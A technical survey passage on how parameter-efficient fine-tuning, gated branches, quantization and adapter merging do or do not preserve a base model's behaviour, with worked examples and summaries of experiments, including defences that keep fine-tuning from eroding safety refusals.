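A limit on the size of the weight change ΔW does not require a protected sample. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If training keeps the spectral norm of ΔW below c, the layer's output moves by at most c‖x‖ for every input x. With c = 0.01 and an input of length 50, the output moves by at most 0.5. An engineer can enforce the limit by scaling ΔW down whenever a training step pushes its norm above c, and could in principle give outsiders a cryptographic proof of having done so.

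LoRA's low rank restricts the directions of an update, but not its size. A rank of 1 allows only one input direction and one output direction, but sets no fixed limit on how large the entries of B and A can become during training.

Engineers also need to know how much later layers can amplify a change to turn a limit on the weights into a limit on the final outputs. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than K times that amount. When layers run one after another, their constants multiply. Suppose a change in the first of 32 layers moves that layer's output by 0.001. The final output moves by at most about 0.02 if each of the other 31 layers has a constant of 1.1, but the bound rises to about 2 million if each has a constant of 2.

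Such a bound would be true but too loose to be useful. It assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can, but the direction that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next amplifies most, so the real change is usually far smaller. Attention also has no finite amplification constant unless something limits the size of its inputs. An informative bound may therefore require a c so small that the adapter can learn very little. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* makes this drawback clearer by arguing that the size of the updates largely determines how well LoRA learns, and that special initializations succeed mainly because they make the updates larger.

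Even a tight bound on changes to the logits would preserve the model's choice of token only where that choice was clear. If the most likely token leads by 0.5 and no logit moves by more than 0.2, it remains the most likely. If it leads by only 0.1, another token can replace it, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Where refusing and complying are nearly tied, a small change within the bound can switch the model from one to the other.

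Many methods use a penalty instead of a fixed limit, adding a term to the loss that grows as the weights or outputs depart from those of the base model. A penalty discourages change but guarantees no maximum. Suppose a weight starts at 3, the new data favour 5, and the loss is

½(w − 5)² + ½λ(w − 3)².

With λ = 1, the weight settles at 4, and with λ = 9 it settles at 3.2. But if the value that best fits the data is 50 instead of 5, the weight settles at 7.7 even with λ = 9, because it moves further when that value is further away.

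Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared GuardSpace with two penalty methods. Lisa penalizes distance from earlier weights, and AsFT penalizes updates in directions that its designers associate with harm. As the unsafe share of the mathematics data rose from 0% to 20%, the harmfulness rate rose from 2.4% to 20.8% with AsFT and from 14.4% to 23.6% with the better of two versions of Lisa. With GuardSpace, whose projector does not weaken as the unsafe data's influence grows, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%. But AsFT did slightly better than GuardSpace on clean data, so a penalty may be enough when nobody is trying to undo the model's safety training.

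Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that AlignGuard, a method that penalizes changes in alignment during training, gave no protection when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 examples, 5% of them unsafe. The model trained with AlignGuard failed to refuse 71.5% of harmful requests, compared with 60.6% for plain LoRA.

Their own method, CSULoRA, shrinks a finished update instead. Like Safe LoRA, it compares the model's weights from before and after safety training to find directions associated with safety. It keeps the part of the update that lies along those directions on both the input and output sides, and multiplies each remaining part by 1/(1 + λ), so a part with λ = 4 keeps a fifth of its size. λ grows with that part's share of the update. This reduced the failure rate from 60.6% to 1.7%, but the instruction-following score fell from 83.0% to 79.2%. As with Safe LoRA, the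 guarantee concerns the update itself, and the low failure rate is an experimental result.

### Switching the branch off

Tonmoy and colleagues use a switch that runs their adapters only on inputs with audio. Neither a sample nor a bound on size can set as strong a limit. Two other designs apply the same idea to individual tokens within a text.

Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, wanted a language model to guess several tokens at once so that it would write faster. They add special placeholder tokens, called masks, to the end of the text and train the model to fill them in. The adapter runs only at the masks:

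y = Wx + I(t)·BAx,

where I(t) is 1 if the token at position t is a mask and 0 if it is ordinary text. If Wx is 6 and BAx is 1, a mask gives 7 and an ordinary token gives 6, and no amount of training changes the second figure. The design also has to prevent ordinary tokens from attending to masks, since otherwise the adapter's effects would reach them through attention.

The team trained this gated version and an ordinary LoRA adapter on Tulu3-8B, an open chat model. Their total loss curves were almost indistinguishable, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, dropped sharply with ordinary LoRA and held steady with the gated version.

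The guarantee covers every ordinary text and, in exact arithmetic, the whole reply. The model compares each guess with the token it would have chosen without the adapter and discards guesses that do not match. With eight masks, it produced an average of 3.17 tokens per step, and 5.35 on programming problems. However, engineers cannot merge the adapter into the base weights, because it has to switch on and off. The guarantee can be this strong because the adapter only speeds up answers that the base model would have given anyway.

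Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, use a switch for adapters that do change the answer. A short sequence of tokens marks the point in a conversation where the adapter starts running, and the base model alone handles everything before it. They prove that all the internal values computed before the switch are identical to the base model's. Each token attends only to earlier ones, so the adapter cannot affect values computed before it starts.

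The main benefit is speed. A language model stores some of its internal values for each token in a cache to avoid recomputing them. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes those values, so switching to it partway through a conversation means processing the whole text again. Activated LoRA can use the base model's cache, which made a short task, such as checking an answer, up to 35 times faster. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds the method to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and also lets the base model reuse the adapter's cache for the earlier text.

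The proof covers how the model represents the conversation before the adapter is turned on, not what the model writes afterward. If a user makes a harmful request and the model replies with the adapter on, the model's internal values for the request are unchanged, but the adapted weights determine whether it refuses. Turning the adapter off restores the original weights, but the model then continues from text generated with the adapter on.

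These switches work because a simple rule determines where the new behaviour applies: at a mask, after a marker, or when audio is present. A company has no such rule if it wants its chat model to answer customers differently but refuse harmful requests as before. Both kinds of request are ordinary text, so the switch would have to detect the harmful ones, and any it missed would go through the adapter.

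## Is the modified model really identical at the start?

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that the modified model starts out identical to the base model. A zero gate or a zero output matrix guarantees this in exact arithmetic, but a real program rounds its numbers, may load the base model in a compressed format, and may run layers that work differently in training and in use. Any of these can make the two models differ before the first update. Some differences affect only the last binary digit of a logit, but in the worst case below, the modified model gives most of its probability to words that were not in the base model's vocabulary.

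### Equal functions, different bits

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, so any value between them rounds to one or the other.

The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, just over half the gap between 1 and the next number BF16 can represent, so adding them first gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

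A language model adds up thousands of products for every number it computes, and the processor splits each sum into parts that run in parallel. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), how the software libraries for graphics processors (GPUs) split a sum depends on the type of chip and the shape of the matrices. Chip generations also round intermediate results differently. Servers process requests in batches of whatever arrives together, and the batch size also affects how the GPU splits its sums (*LLM-42*, 2026). Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that these changing batch sizes are the main reason language models give different answers to the same request even at settings that should rule out chance.

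Rounding affects some constructions more than others. Adding a branch that outputs zero doesn't change the shapes of the existing matrices, and adding an exact zero involves no rounding. Widening a layer does change the shapes of its matrices, so the library may split the sum differently and return different last digits, even if every new term is zero.

Duplicating units can also introduce rounding error. In the small network from the section on enlargement, splitting an outgoing weight of 4 between two copies gives each exactly 2. With three copies, each should get 4/3, which BF16 stores as 1.3359375. If the unit's value is 5, the copies together contribute about 20.04 instead of 20, before the program rounds the result. LoRA variants that subtract the starting product B₀A₀ from the base weights have a similar problem. The subtraction and the later addition cancel in exact arithmetic, but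 the program rounds each separately.

One of Khemais's conditions for a silent branch to change no bits is that every value inside the branch is finite. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every later calculation that uses it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that this is a practical risk in FP16, whose largest value is 65,504. A branch value of 70,000 would overflow to infinity in that format, and multiplying it by a gate of zero would make the output NaN. BF16 covers roughly the same range as FP32, so overflow is much less likely.

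The other condition is that the values flowing past the branch contain no negative zero. The standard format has two zeros, +0 and −0, which are equal in value but differ in one bit. Since −0 plus +0 gives +0, adding a silent branch can flip that bit. The two models remain functionally identical but are no longer bit-exact. Both conditions also assume that the rest of the network runs the same operations in the same order as before.

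Khemais tested a transformer with four blocks of width 128, inserting a gated block between the second and third. Before comparing outputs, Khemais verified that none of the 4,096 values at the insertion point was −0 and that all 4,096 outputs of the new branch were finite. All 1,600 logits then matched the base model's bit for bit. The small sample matters little, because once the values leave the new block unchanged, every later operation repeats exactly. The setting is a bigger limitation, since the test ran on a CPU, in FP32, with one fixed order of computation. Khemais has yet to repeat it on a GPU and in BF16. The proof should carry over if the GPU keeps the old order of operations, but software that reorganizes the calculation to accommodate the branch could change that order.

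Lok also found no difference in logits after enlarging a model, but he had first switched off three features of his normal recipe, including noise in the copied blocks and a small warm-up of the gates. The noise reaches the output unless the gates start at exactly zero, so a team that uses the full recipe would need to check its own model rather than rely on his measurement.

### What a different last bit can do

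When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks. Yuan and colleagues tested four unmodified language models with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In one BF16 example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

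The table shows the standard deviation of the results across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 | 9,190 |
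| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 | 119 |

On a test of 30 problems, 9.15 points is slightly less than three problems. The change in length is more striking because it shows that whole answers differed. FP32 removed the variation here, but accuracy still varied slightly on some other tests, with standard deviations of up to 0.37 points.

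Yuan and colleagues recommend a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and does all calculations in FP32. Thinking Machines Lab has published GPU routines that return the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* notes that serving software has begun to adopt these routines.

An ordinary deployed model, then, does not give bit-identical outputs from one hour to the next. A modification that changes only the last bits adds the kind of variation that users of the base model already tolerate, but this variation makes errors harder to find. An engineer who sees different outputs after adding a branch first has to rule out hardware and batch size by running both models on the same machine with the same batch. Deciding whether any remaining difference is more than chance takes a statistical test, which a later section covers.

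### Noise, normalization and dropout

Larger breaks come from the design of the network or the method, and a few are deliberate, such as the noise that Chen and colleagues sometimes add to copied units. In the small network, the copied unit was ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), both copies had outgoing weights of 2, and the output for (2, 1) stayed at 40. If noise turns the second copy into ReLU(3.02x₁ − 1.01x₂), its value rises from 5 to 5.03 and the output becomes 40.06. For the input (200, 100), the same noise changes the output from 4,000 to 4,006, so small noise in the weights does not by itself guarantee a small change in the output.

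The unequal split in LEMON and the cancelling noise in HyperCloning both avoid this break by making the copies differ without changing the function. OpenAI's team had no such method when it doubled OpenAI Five's LSTM.

Batch normalization causes several problems, one of which comes from the learned multiplier it gives each unit. Chen and colleagues point out that a copied unit needs the multiplier of the unit it came from. If a program makes separate random choices of which unit to copy the weights from and which to copy the multiplier from, it can combine one unit's weights with another's multiplier, and the new unit then matches neither.

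An inserted layer is harder to get right, because Chen and colleagues set its scale and offset from statistics measured beforehand. If a unit's values then had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the new layer computes

2 × (v − 4)/2 + 4 = v.

Suppose a new batch normalization layer has a scale of 2 and a shift of 4. If a batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the layer returns an input of 6 unchanged. If the next batch has a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation, the layer turns 6 into 2 × (6 − 5)/2 + 4 = 5. After training, the layer uses stored running averages instead of each batch's own statistics. If the stored mean is 4 and the stored standard deviation is 2, it always returns 6 for an input of 6. An engineer who compares the original and modified models only in this evaluation mode may therefore find them identical, although the new layer will already change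 its input at the first training step.

The running averages can also alter a base model whose weights are frozen. According to the *Troubleshooting* page for PEFT, a widely used adapter library maintained by the company Hugging Face, batch normalization layers keep updating their averages while an adapter trains, and PEFT does not save those averages with the adapter.

Suppose a unit's stored mean is 4, the new data have a mean of 10, and each batch moves the stored mean a tenth of the way towards that batch's mean, which is a common setting. After ten batches the stored mean is about 7.9. With a standard deviation of 2, a value of 6 that used to normalize to 1 now normalizes to about −1. Removing the adapter does not restore the original model, even though its weights have not changed. Saving only the adapter and loading it onto a fresh copy of the base model causes the opposite mismatch,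 because the adapter runs with averages it did not train with.

Hugging Face recommends saving the batch normalization layers along with the adapter so that the trained model can be reproduced. Keeping those layers in evaluation mode during training would protect the base model, since their averages then stay fixed. The problem mostly affects image models, because language models normally use LayerNorm or a similar method, which stores no averages.

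Dropout left on by mistake produces random differences. In the small network before widening, y = 5h₁ + 4h₂, with both terms equal to 20. At a dropout rate of 10%, the program divides the surviving values by 0.9, so the output is 44.4 if both units survive and 22.2 if only one does. Switching both models to evaluation mode fixes this, and Hugging Face lists it first among the checks for unexplained variation. The base model varies in the same way, so the error is in the test rather than the modification. Dropout inside a LoRA adapter doesn't affect the output at the start, because the matrix B is zero.

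### When quantization has already changed the base model

To save memory, engineers often quantize a large model before attaching an adapter, rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 with 4 bits). QLoRA, a popular method introduced in 2023, freezes the quantized weights and trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on top. The adapter's output starts at zero, so the modified model is initially identical to the quantized model, but rounding has already made that model different from the original.

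Suppose a layer's weight matrix has the rows (3.2, 1) and (2, 1.1), and quantization rounds every weight to a whole number, giving the rows (3, 1) and (2, 1). For the input (1, 1), the original layer outputs (4.2, 3.1) and the quantized layer outputs (4, 3). Adding a zero adapter leaves the quantized layer's output at (4, 3).

Starting the adapter at some other value can reduce the error but usually can't remove all of it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that LoRA can reach the original weights only if the rank of the quantization error is no higher than the rank of the adapter. In the example, the error W − Q has the rows (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1), so its rank is 2. The best rank-1 adapter cancels the 0.2 and leaves the 0.1, so the output becomes (4.2, 3). In a real layer with thousands of rows and columns, the rounding errors have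 almost no pattern, and their rank is normally far higher than that of any practical adapter.

To reduce the error, *LoftQ* (2023) quantizes the weights, finds the low-rank product BA closest to the resulting error, subtracts that product from the original weights, quantizes what is left, and repeats. The adapter then starts with the last product instead of zero, which in this case brings the modified model closer to the original. *LoftQ* reports better results than QLoRA on language understanding, question answering and summarization, with the clearest advantage at very low precision, such as 2 bits.

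*CLoQ* (2025) also identifies that a zero start suffers most at very low precision. It uses sample data to choose a starting adapter that accounts for the inputs each layer receives. For Llama-2-7B, this takes 0.7 hours, about as long as the 0.6 hours for *LoftQ*.

Reducing the error in a model's weights may not reduce the error in its outputs. PEFT's function for applying LoftQ to a quantized model therefore lets engineers add a check after each layer. Hugging Face's LoRA guide suggests comparing the model's logits with those of the unquantized original and keeping the new starting values only if they bring the logits closer to the original's.

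Whether a QLoRA model is identical at the start depends on which model it is compared with. If a company already runs the quantized model, adding a zero adapter preserves that model's function in exact arithmetic. But if the developer tested the model's safety at full precision and a customer then quantizes it, quantization may change its behavior before any fine-tuning, and the zero adapter will preserve any such change.

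### New words and other additions

Adapting a model to a new language or subject often means adding tokens to its vocabulary. Each new token needs a row of weights in the output layer. Setting that row to zero does not preserve the model's function, because the softmax function turns a logit of 0 into e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the sum over all tokens. The new token therefore gets a nonzero probability, which lowers the probabilities of the existing tokens.

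Suppose this sum is 500 for the old vocabulary and one token contributes 300 of it, which gives that token a probability of 60%. Adding 1,000 new tokens with logits of 0 raises the sum to 1,500. Every old probability falls to a third of what it was, so the 60% becomes 20%, and the new tokens together receive two thirds of the total probability. Greedy decoding doesn't reveal the change, because it still picks the same token, whose logit of about 5.7 remains the highest. A chatbot that samples from these probabilities would produce an untrained token about two thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the size of the old sum. If it were 500,000, the new tokens would receive only 0.2% of the probability.

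A new token has zero probability only if its logit is minus infinity, which engineers can arrange by masking the token until training begins. A very negative logit works almost as well. With logits of −20, the 1,000 new tokens together add about 0.000002 to the sum of 500, which FP32 rounds away. Some models avoid the problem because their output layer already has spare rows. The old sum includes those rows, so using them for new tokens changes nothing until their weights change.

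New tokens can also change how the tokenizer splits existing text. If "immunotherapy" used to be two tokens and becomes one, the model receives an untrained vector in place of two familiar ones. This changes its output even if the new token never appears in an answer. The modified model can therefore match the original on every sequence of old tokens and still produce different output for the same written sentence. Adding only special markers that never occur in ordinary text prevents this.

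Other PEFT options can change the model in ways that a zero adapter cannot undo. For example, PEFT can build a deeper model by running some layers twice without storing extra copies. In the guide's example, a model with layers 0 to 4 becomes one that runs layers 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, each with its own adapter. Even if every adapter starts at zero, the new model differs from the original because it runs layers 2 and 3 twice.

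When engineers turn a language model into a classifier, the software adds an output layer with random weights, and there is no earlier classification function to preserve. Hugging Face warns engineers to save this layer with the adapter. Otherwise, the program creates a different random layer the next time it loads the model, and the results change completely.

### Merging an adapter and taking it off again

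Merging a trained LoRA adapter into the base weights preserves the model's function in exact arithmetic, but rounding in BF16 can change it. For example, a weight of 1 plus an update of 0.003 rounds back to 1, so the update is lost. With an update of 0.005, the weight rounds to 1.0078125, which makes the change more than 50% larger than intended.

In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model merging leads to different output*, a user described merging an adapter in FP32 into a 32-layer model with BF16 weights. The model turns each sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers, and only about 10% of them were the same after merging. Half of the differences were no larger than about 0.03, but the most extreme were −0.31 and 0.5, and the root-mean-square difference was 0.046. The reply was that some loss of precision is inevitable and that stronger quantization makes it worse. It is hard to judge how much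 this would matter for searching or comparing sentences without knowing how large the numbers themselves were.

Merging a zero adapter into weights of the same precision changes nothing, so this difference appears only after training. It still matters for any claim about the finished model, because the deployed model may not be the one the team tested.

Rounding also means that subtracting the adapter's product, which Hu and colleagues say restores the old weights, may restore them only approximately. Suppose a BF16 weight is about 0.0100 and the update is 0.5. Their sum rounds to 0.51171875, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.01171875, about 17% more than the original weight. Saving a copy of the base model is safer, as long as merging doesn't change the copy too. Bakshi (2025), in *TIL*, merged an adapter into a 32-layer Llama model and then called PEFT's function for retrieving the base model.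 The function returned the merged weights, and all 224 matrices that Bakshi compared differed from those in a freshly loaded base model.

Merging into 4-bit weights is riskier because the allowed values are far apart. In the thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a forum member advises first converting the quantized weights to a more precise format, which keeps their rounded values but can also represent the adapter's small changes. Quantizing the merged model again would bring the rounding error back. *QA-LoRA* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) avoids this error by restricting the adapter. Its quantized format stores one adjustable offset for each group of weights, and its adapter adds the same amount to every weight in a group. Merging then changes only the offsets, so the weights stay compressed without losing accuracy.

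Switching off an unmerged adapter restores the base model exactly only if training changed nothing outside the adapter. PEFT can train a model's biases, the constants that its layers add to their results, together with LoRA. Hugging Face warns that disabling the adapter then no longer gives the base model's output. If a layer computed 3x + 1 and training moved the bias to 1.4, the layer's output is still 0.4 too high on every input after the adapter is switched off. Leaving the biases frozen, which is the default, prevents this.

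Initializations such as PiSSA leave a larger gap, because they initially move part of the base weights into the adapter. PEFT can convert the trained result into an ordinary adapter for the original weights by subtracting the starting product, B₀A₀, from the trained product, BA. The converted adapter can have twice the rank of the original adapter, so it takes up twice as much storage, but engineers can switch it off without damaging the model.

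An adapter can also keep affecting the model's output after it is disabled, through stored intermediate values. With Activated LoRA, the base model and the adapter can share cached values for the text that precedes the adapter's activation. Once the adapter has added its own values to that cache, the base model can no longer use it safely. Hugging Face's example copies the shared cache before the adapter adds to it and gives the clean copy to the base model.

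A user can also accidentally merge an adapter in some layers but not others. PEFT's status check reports such a model as "irregular", and Hugging Face advises reloading the whole model rather than trying to repair it.

### Restarting without the optimizer's memory

Two models can have the same weights and outputs and still train differently, because training also depends on the optimizer's running averages, which are not part of the function. Khemais tested whether a training run could be interrupted and resumed without changing its losses. The control was an uninterrupted run of 500 steps, with a new block added at step 300. A second run stopped after 400 steps and saved the model and the averages kept by AdamW, a variant of Adam. A new process then loaded them and trained for the last 100 steps. The losses matched the control's bit for bit at all 500 steps.

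Khemais then repeated the restart but threw away the saved averages. The loss still matched at step 401, because the program calculates it before updating the weights. That update used the wrong averages, so the two runs differed from step 402 onward.

The first steps after such a restart can be much too large. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been swinging between about −1 and 1, with an average of 0.1. Adam divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so it moves the parameter by only about a tenth of the learning rate. With the averages erased and the step count back at one, Adam uses only a single gradient, whose average and typical size have the same magnitude, so it moves the parameter by the full learning rate. Loading the saved averages prevents this. They add two numbers for every trained parameter. This takes little storage for an adapter, but about twice as much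 as the model itself when every parameter trains and all the numbers have the same precision.

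## How far do the outputs move once training begins?

A modified model that starts out identical to the base model has no drift at first, but any training step that lowers the loss must change some of its outputs, because the loss depends on the model only through them. For LoRA, the first step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about η‖G‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖G‖ is the size of the gradient for the matrix B (*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, 2026). This doesn't measure how much the same step changes the outputs for inputs outside the training data, which also matters for protecting the base model's other behaviour.

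### One gradient step on a LoRA adapter

A LoRA layer computes h = Wx + BAx, with W frozen, A random and B at zero. Suppose a program takes one step of plain gradient descent on a single input x, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. While B is zero, A has no gradient, so only B moves:

B = −ηg(Ax)ᵀ.

For any other input x′, the layer's output therefore changes by

BAx′ = −ηg(Ax · Ax′),

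where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the same step with the scaling factor that LoRA programs usually apply to BA. The factor enters twice, so at a common setting of 2 the first change is four times as large.

In this example, a layer has three inputs, one output and weights W = (3, 1, 2), and the randomly drawn rows of A are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). For the training input (1, 0, 0), the layer outputs 3, but the correct output is 5. With the loss ½(h − 5)², g is −2, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes B to (0.2, 0). The last column shows the effect of the same step if W were trained directly, without LoRA.

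| Input | Ax | Output before | After one LoRA step | After one step on W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the training input | (1, 0) | 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |

The input (0, 0, 1) shares no nonzero entry with the training input, so a step on W doesn't change its output. The LoRA step changes that output as much as it changes the training input's output, because A turns the two inputs into lists that overlap.

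With a random A, some overlap is normal. If x′ is as long as x and at right angles to it, the output on x′ typically moves about 1/√r as far as the output on x, where r is the adapter's rank. The ratio is a quarter at rank 16 and a sixteenth at rank 256. Full fine-tuning rarely avoids this problem, since the inputs to a layer of a real model usually have a lot in common.

The output on x′ stays the same only if g is zero or Ax · Ax′ is exactly zero. A random A almost never makes that product zero, though projection methods choose the adapter so that it is zero for a protected sample. So after the first training step, the outputs are no longer guaranteed to match the original model's, even on inputs that weren't used in training.

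The same conclusion holds with the Adam optimizer, although the formula is different. B becomes (0.1, 0), and the output for (0, 0, 1) rises to 2.1. It would rise by the same amount if the error on the training input were a hundred times smaller.

Over many steps the changes accumulate. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) shows that after T steps of plain gradient descent, the adapter has changed the layer's weights by

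−η(G₀ + G₁ + … + G_{T−1})AᵀA,

apart from an error of order η³. Each G is the gradient that W would have received at that step. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if they point in different directions, they partly cancel. The algebra doesn't determine which will happen, so the size of the drift is a matter for measurement.

### A small gate can hide a large change

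For a gated block, y = x + αR(x), the first section gave the exact quantity to measure:

|α| × the mean size of R(x).

Khemais first recorded only the gate α, which stayed small, and then ran a follow-up that recorded both factors. He added a new block to a small language model that predicts text one character at a time, and kept the rest of the model frozen for 1,000 steps. The gate's learning rate was 0.001 in every run. Only the branch's learning rate varied, except that the slowest run also used weight decay.

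| Branch learning rate | Final gate | Growth of the branch's output | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.108 | 45.1 times | 1.125 |
| 0.0001 | 0.383 | 4.8 times | 0.427 |
| 0.00001 | 0.644 | 1.4 times | 0.204 |
| 0.000002, with weight decay | 0.626 | 1.0 times | 0.152 |

The run with the smallest gate drifted the furthest, 7.4 times as far as the run that drifted least and about 5.5 times as far as the run with the largest gate. Where the branch could learn quickly, its output grew so much that even a small gate let through a large change. Gate size alone was therefore not a reliable measure of safety in these runs.

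Each learning rate had only one run, so the sizes of these differences may not be typical. The drift column also uses a root-mean-square over one batch in place of the true mean. But one counterexample is enough to show that the gate is an unreliable measure of drift, and a 45-fold growth in the other factor is hard to attribute to chance. The formula covers only the block's own output, which later layers can amplify or dampen before it reaches the logits.

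In another of Khemais's experiments, the gate started at 1 and the output weights at zero. When Khemais added the block early in training, its gate shrank to 0.52 over the next 1,200 steps. To measure the block's contribution, Khemais periodically set the gate to zero, measured the loss on held-out text, and restored the gate. At first the loss was lower without the block, but from about step 650 it was lower with it, although the gate was still shrinking. This was also a single run, but again the gate's value was a poor guide to the block's contribution.

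### Removing the branch

Deleting the block would restore the base model exactly in all four runs in the table, because nothing else had changed. This is true whether the drift was 0.152 or 1.125, so being able to remove a branch is not evidence that the model stays close to the original while the branch is in place.

A model can also stay close to the original even when deleting the added branch would not restore the original. Suppose the base model is y = 3x, and training changes both the 3 and the branch. The 3 falls to 2.5, and the branch learns to add 0.6x. Together they give 3.1x, which is close to the original, but deleting the branch leaves 2.5x, because the branch was offsetting the change in the base. Khemais's software avoids this by logging the old values before it inserts a block, which amounts to keeping a saved copy.

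### Forgetting with the original weights frozen

Lok's growth experiment shows how much a model's outputs can drift when its original weights are frozen. Lok enlarged a base model trained on Wikipedia articles from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 blocks after the last of its 12 original layers. Each new block was a copy of an original one, and the enlarged model at first gave the same logits as the base model. Each later stage of training consisted of ten passes over about 118 million tokens of new text. Lok repeated every condition with three random seeds.

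| Training after growth | Original weights | Text used for the test | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Frozen | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92.2 to 93.3 |
| Code, after books | Frozen | Books | 28.3 to 28.4 | 437.0 to 480.7 |
| New text mixed with old | Trained | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 125.5 to 127.7 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token. A rise from 25.9 to 93 means this probability fell to about 28% of its earlier value. Freezing did not prevent the drop because the new blocks sit between the last original layer and the output layer, so they changed what the frozen output layer received on every text, including Wikipedia articles.

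The most striking figure is the rise from 28 to 481 on the books. The new blocks had learned the books in the previous stage, and training on code then overwrote what they had learned. Lok's protocol implies that the original weights stayed frozen here too, but that could not protect knowledge stored only in the new blocks. To keep that knowledge, a team would have had to freeze the new blocks as well before training on code.

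Only the run in the third row trained the whole model. Its perplexity on Wikipedia rose more than in the runs with frozen weights, even though its training data included some of the old text. This may mean that freezing limits forgetting, but freezing wasn't the only difference between the runs. The third run also used the three features that Lok had switched off for the others, including an extra training term that pulled the model towards the base model's outputs.

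Lok mainly wanted to know whether growth adds lasting capacity. To measure capacity, Lok calculated how the outputs would change if each gate moved slightly, and counted how many of these changes were independent of one another and of a sample of the changes that the old parameters could produce. The count at the moment of growth was 36, one for each new block. When Lok disabled a quarter of the blocks, it fell to 27, which confirms that it tracks working blocks. The count was still 36 after every kind of training in the table. For blocks that started with zero output weights instead of zero gates, the count rose from 0 to 36.

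So the model kept its capacity but lost its function. Lok illustrates the difference with a linear model, y = θx, whose output changes with θ at a rate of x, whatever the value of θ. Therefore y = 3x and y = −50x have the same count, 1, but very different outputs. In the enlarged model, training put the same capacity to a new use. The directions that the gates controlled after training on books were almost at right angles to those after training on code (a median angle of about 86 degrees).

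This is strong evidence that a model can lose its old behaviour despite an exact start, spare capacity, or frozen weights. How much it forgets depends on the case. Lok tested one small base model, placed all the new blocks after the original ones, and trained for thousands of steps on text unlike its original training data. *LLaMA Pro* spread its new blocks through a larger model and found only small losses on general tests.

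### One adapter, then six

Shuttleworth and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on one task with LoRA tended to forget less than fully fine-tuned models, even when both reached the same accuracy on the task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on six classification tasks and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on a sample of its original training text. They found the same pattern when they used general tests to compare versions of Llama-2-7B trained on code or mathematics. At high learning rates, however, LoRA led to more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

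The result reversed when the team trained RoBERTa on the six tasks one after another. After each task they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank they tried, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each new adapter began at zero, so it preserved the function of the model as the previous adapter had left it, including any performance already lost on earlier tasks.

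Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the damage to what they call intruder dimensions. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. The singular value decomposition is the standard way to find these parts. After full fine-tuning, the strongest parts closely resembled those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest parts were intruders, which resembled none of the originals. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a direction can be this different from all the originals, with a similarity as low as 1/64 to every one of them at once.

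To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original part of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the other two thirds of the forgetting in that model came from other causes or from intruders the team did not weaken. The result suggests that much of the drift from a LoRA adapter does not improve performance on the new task.

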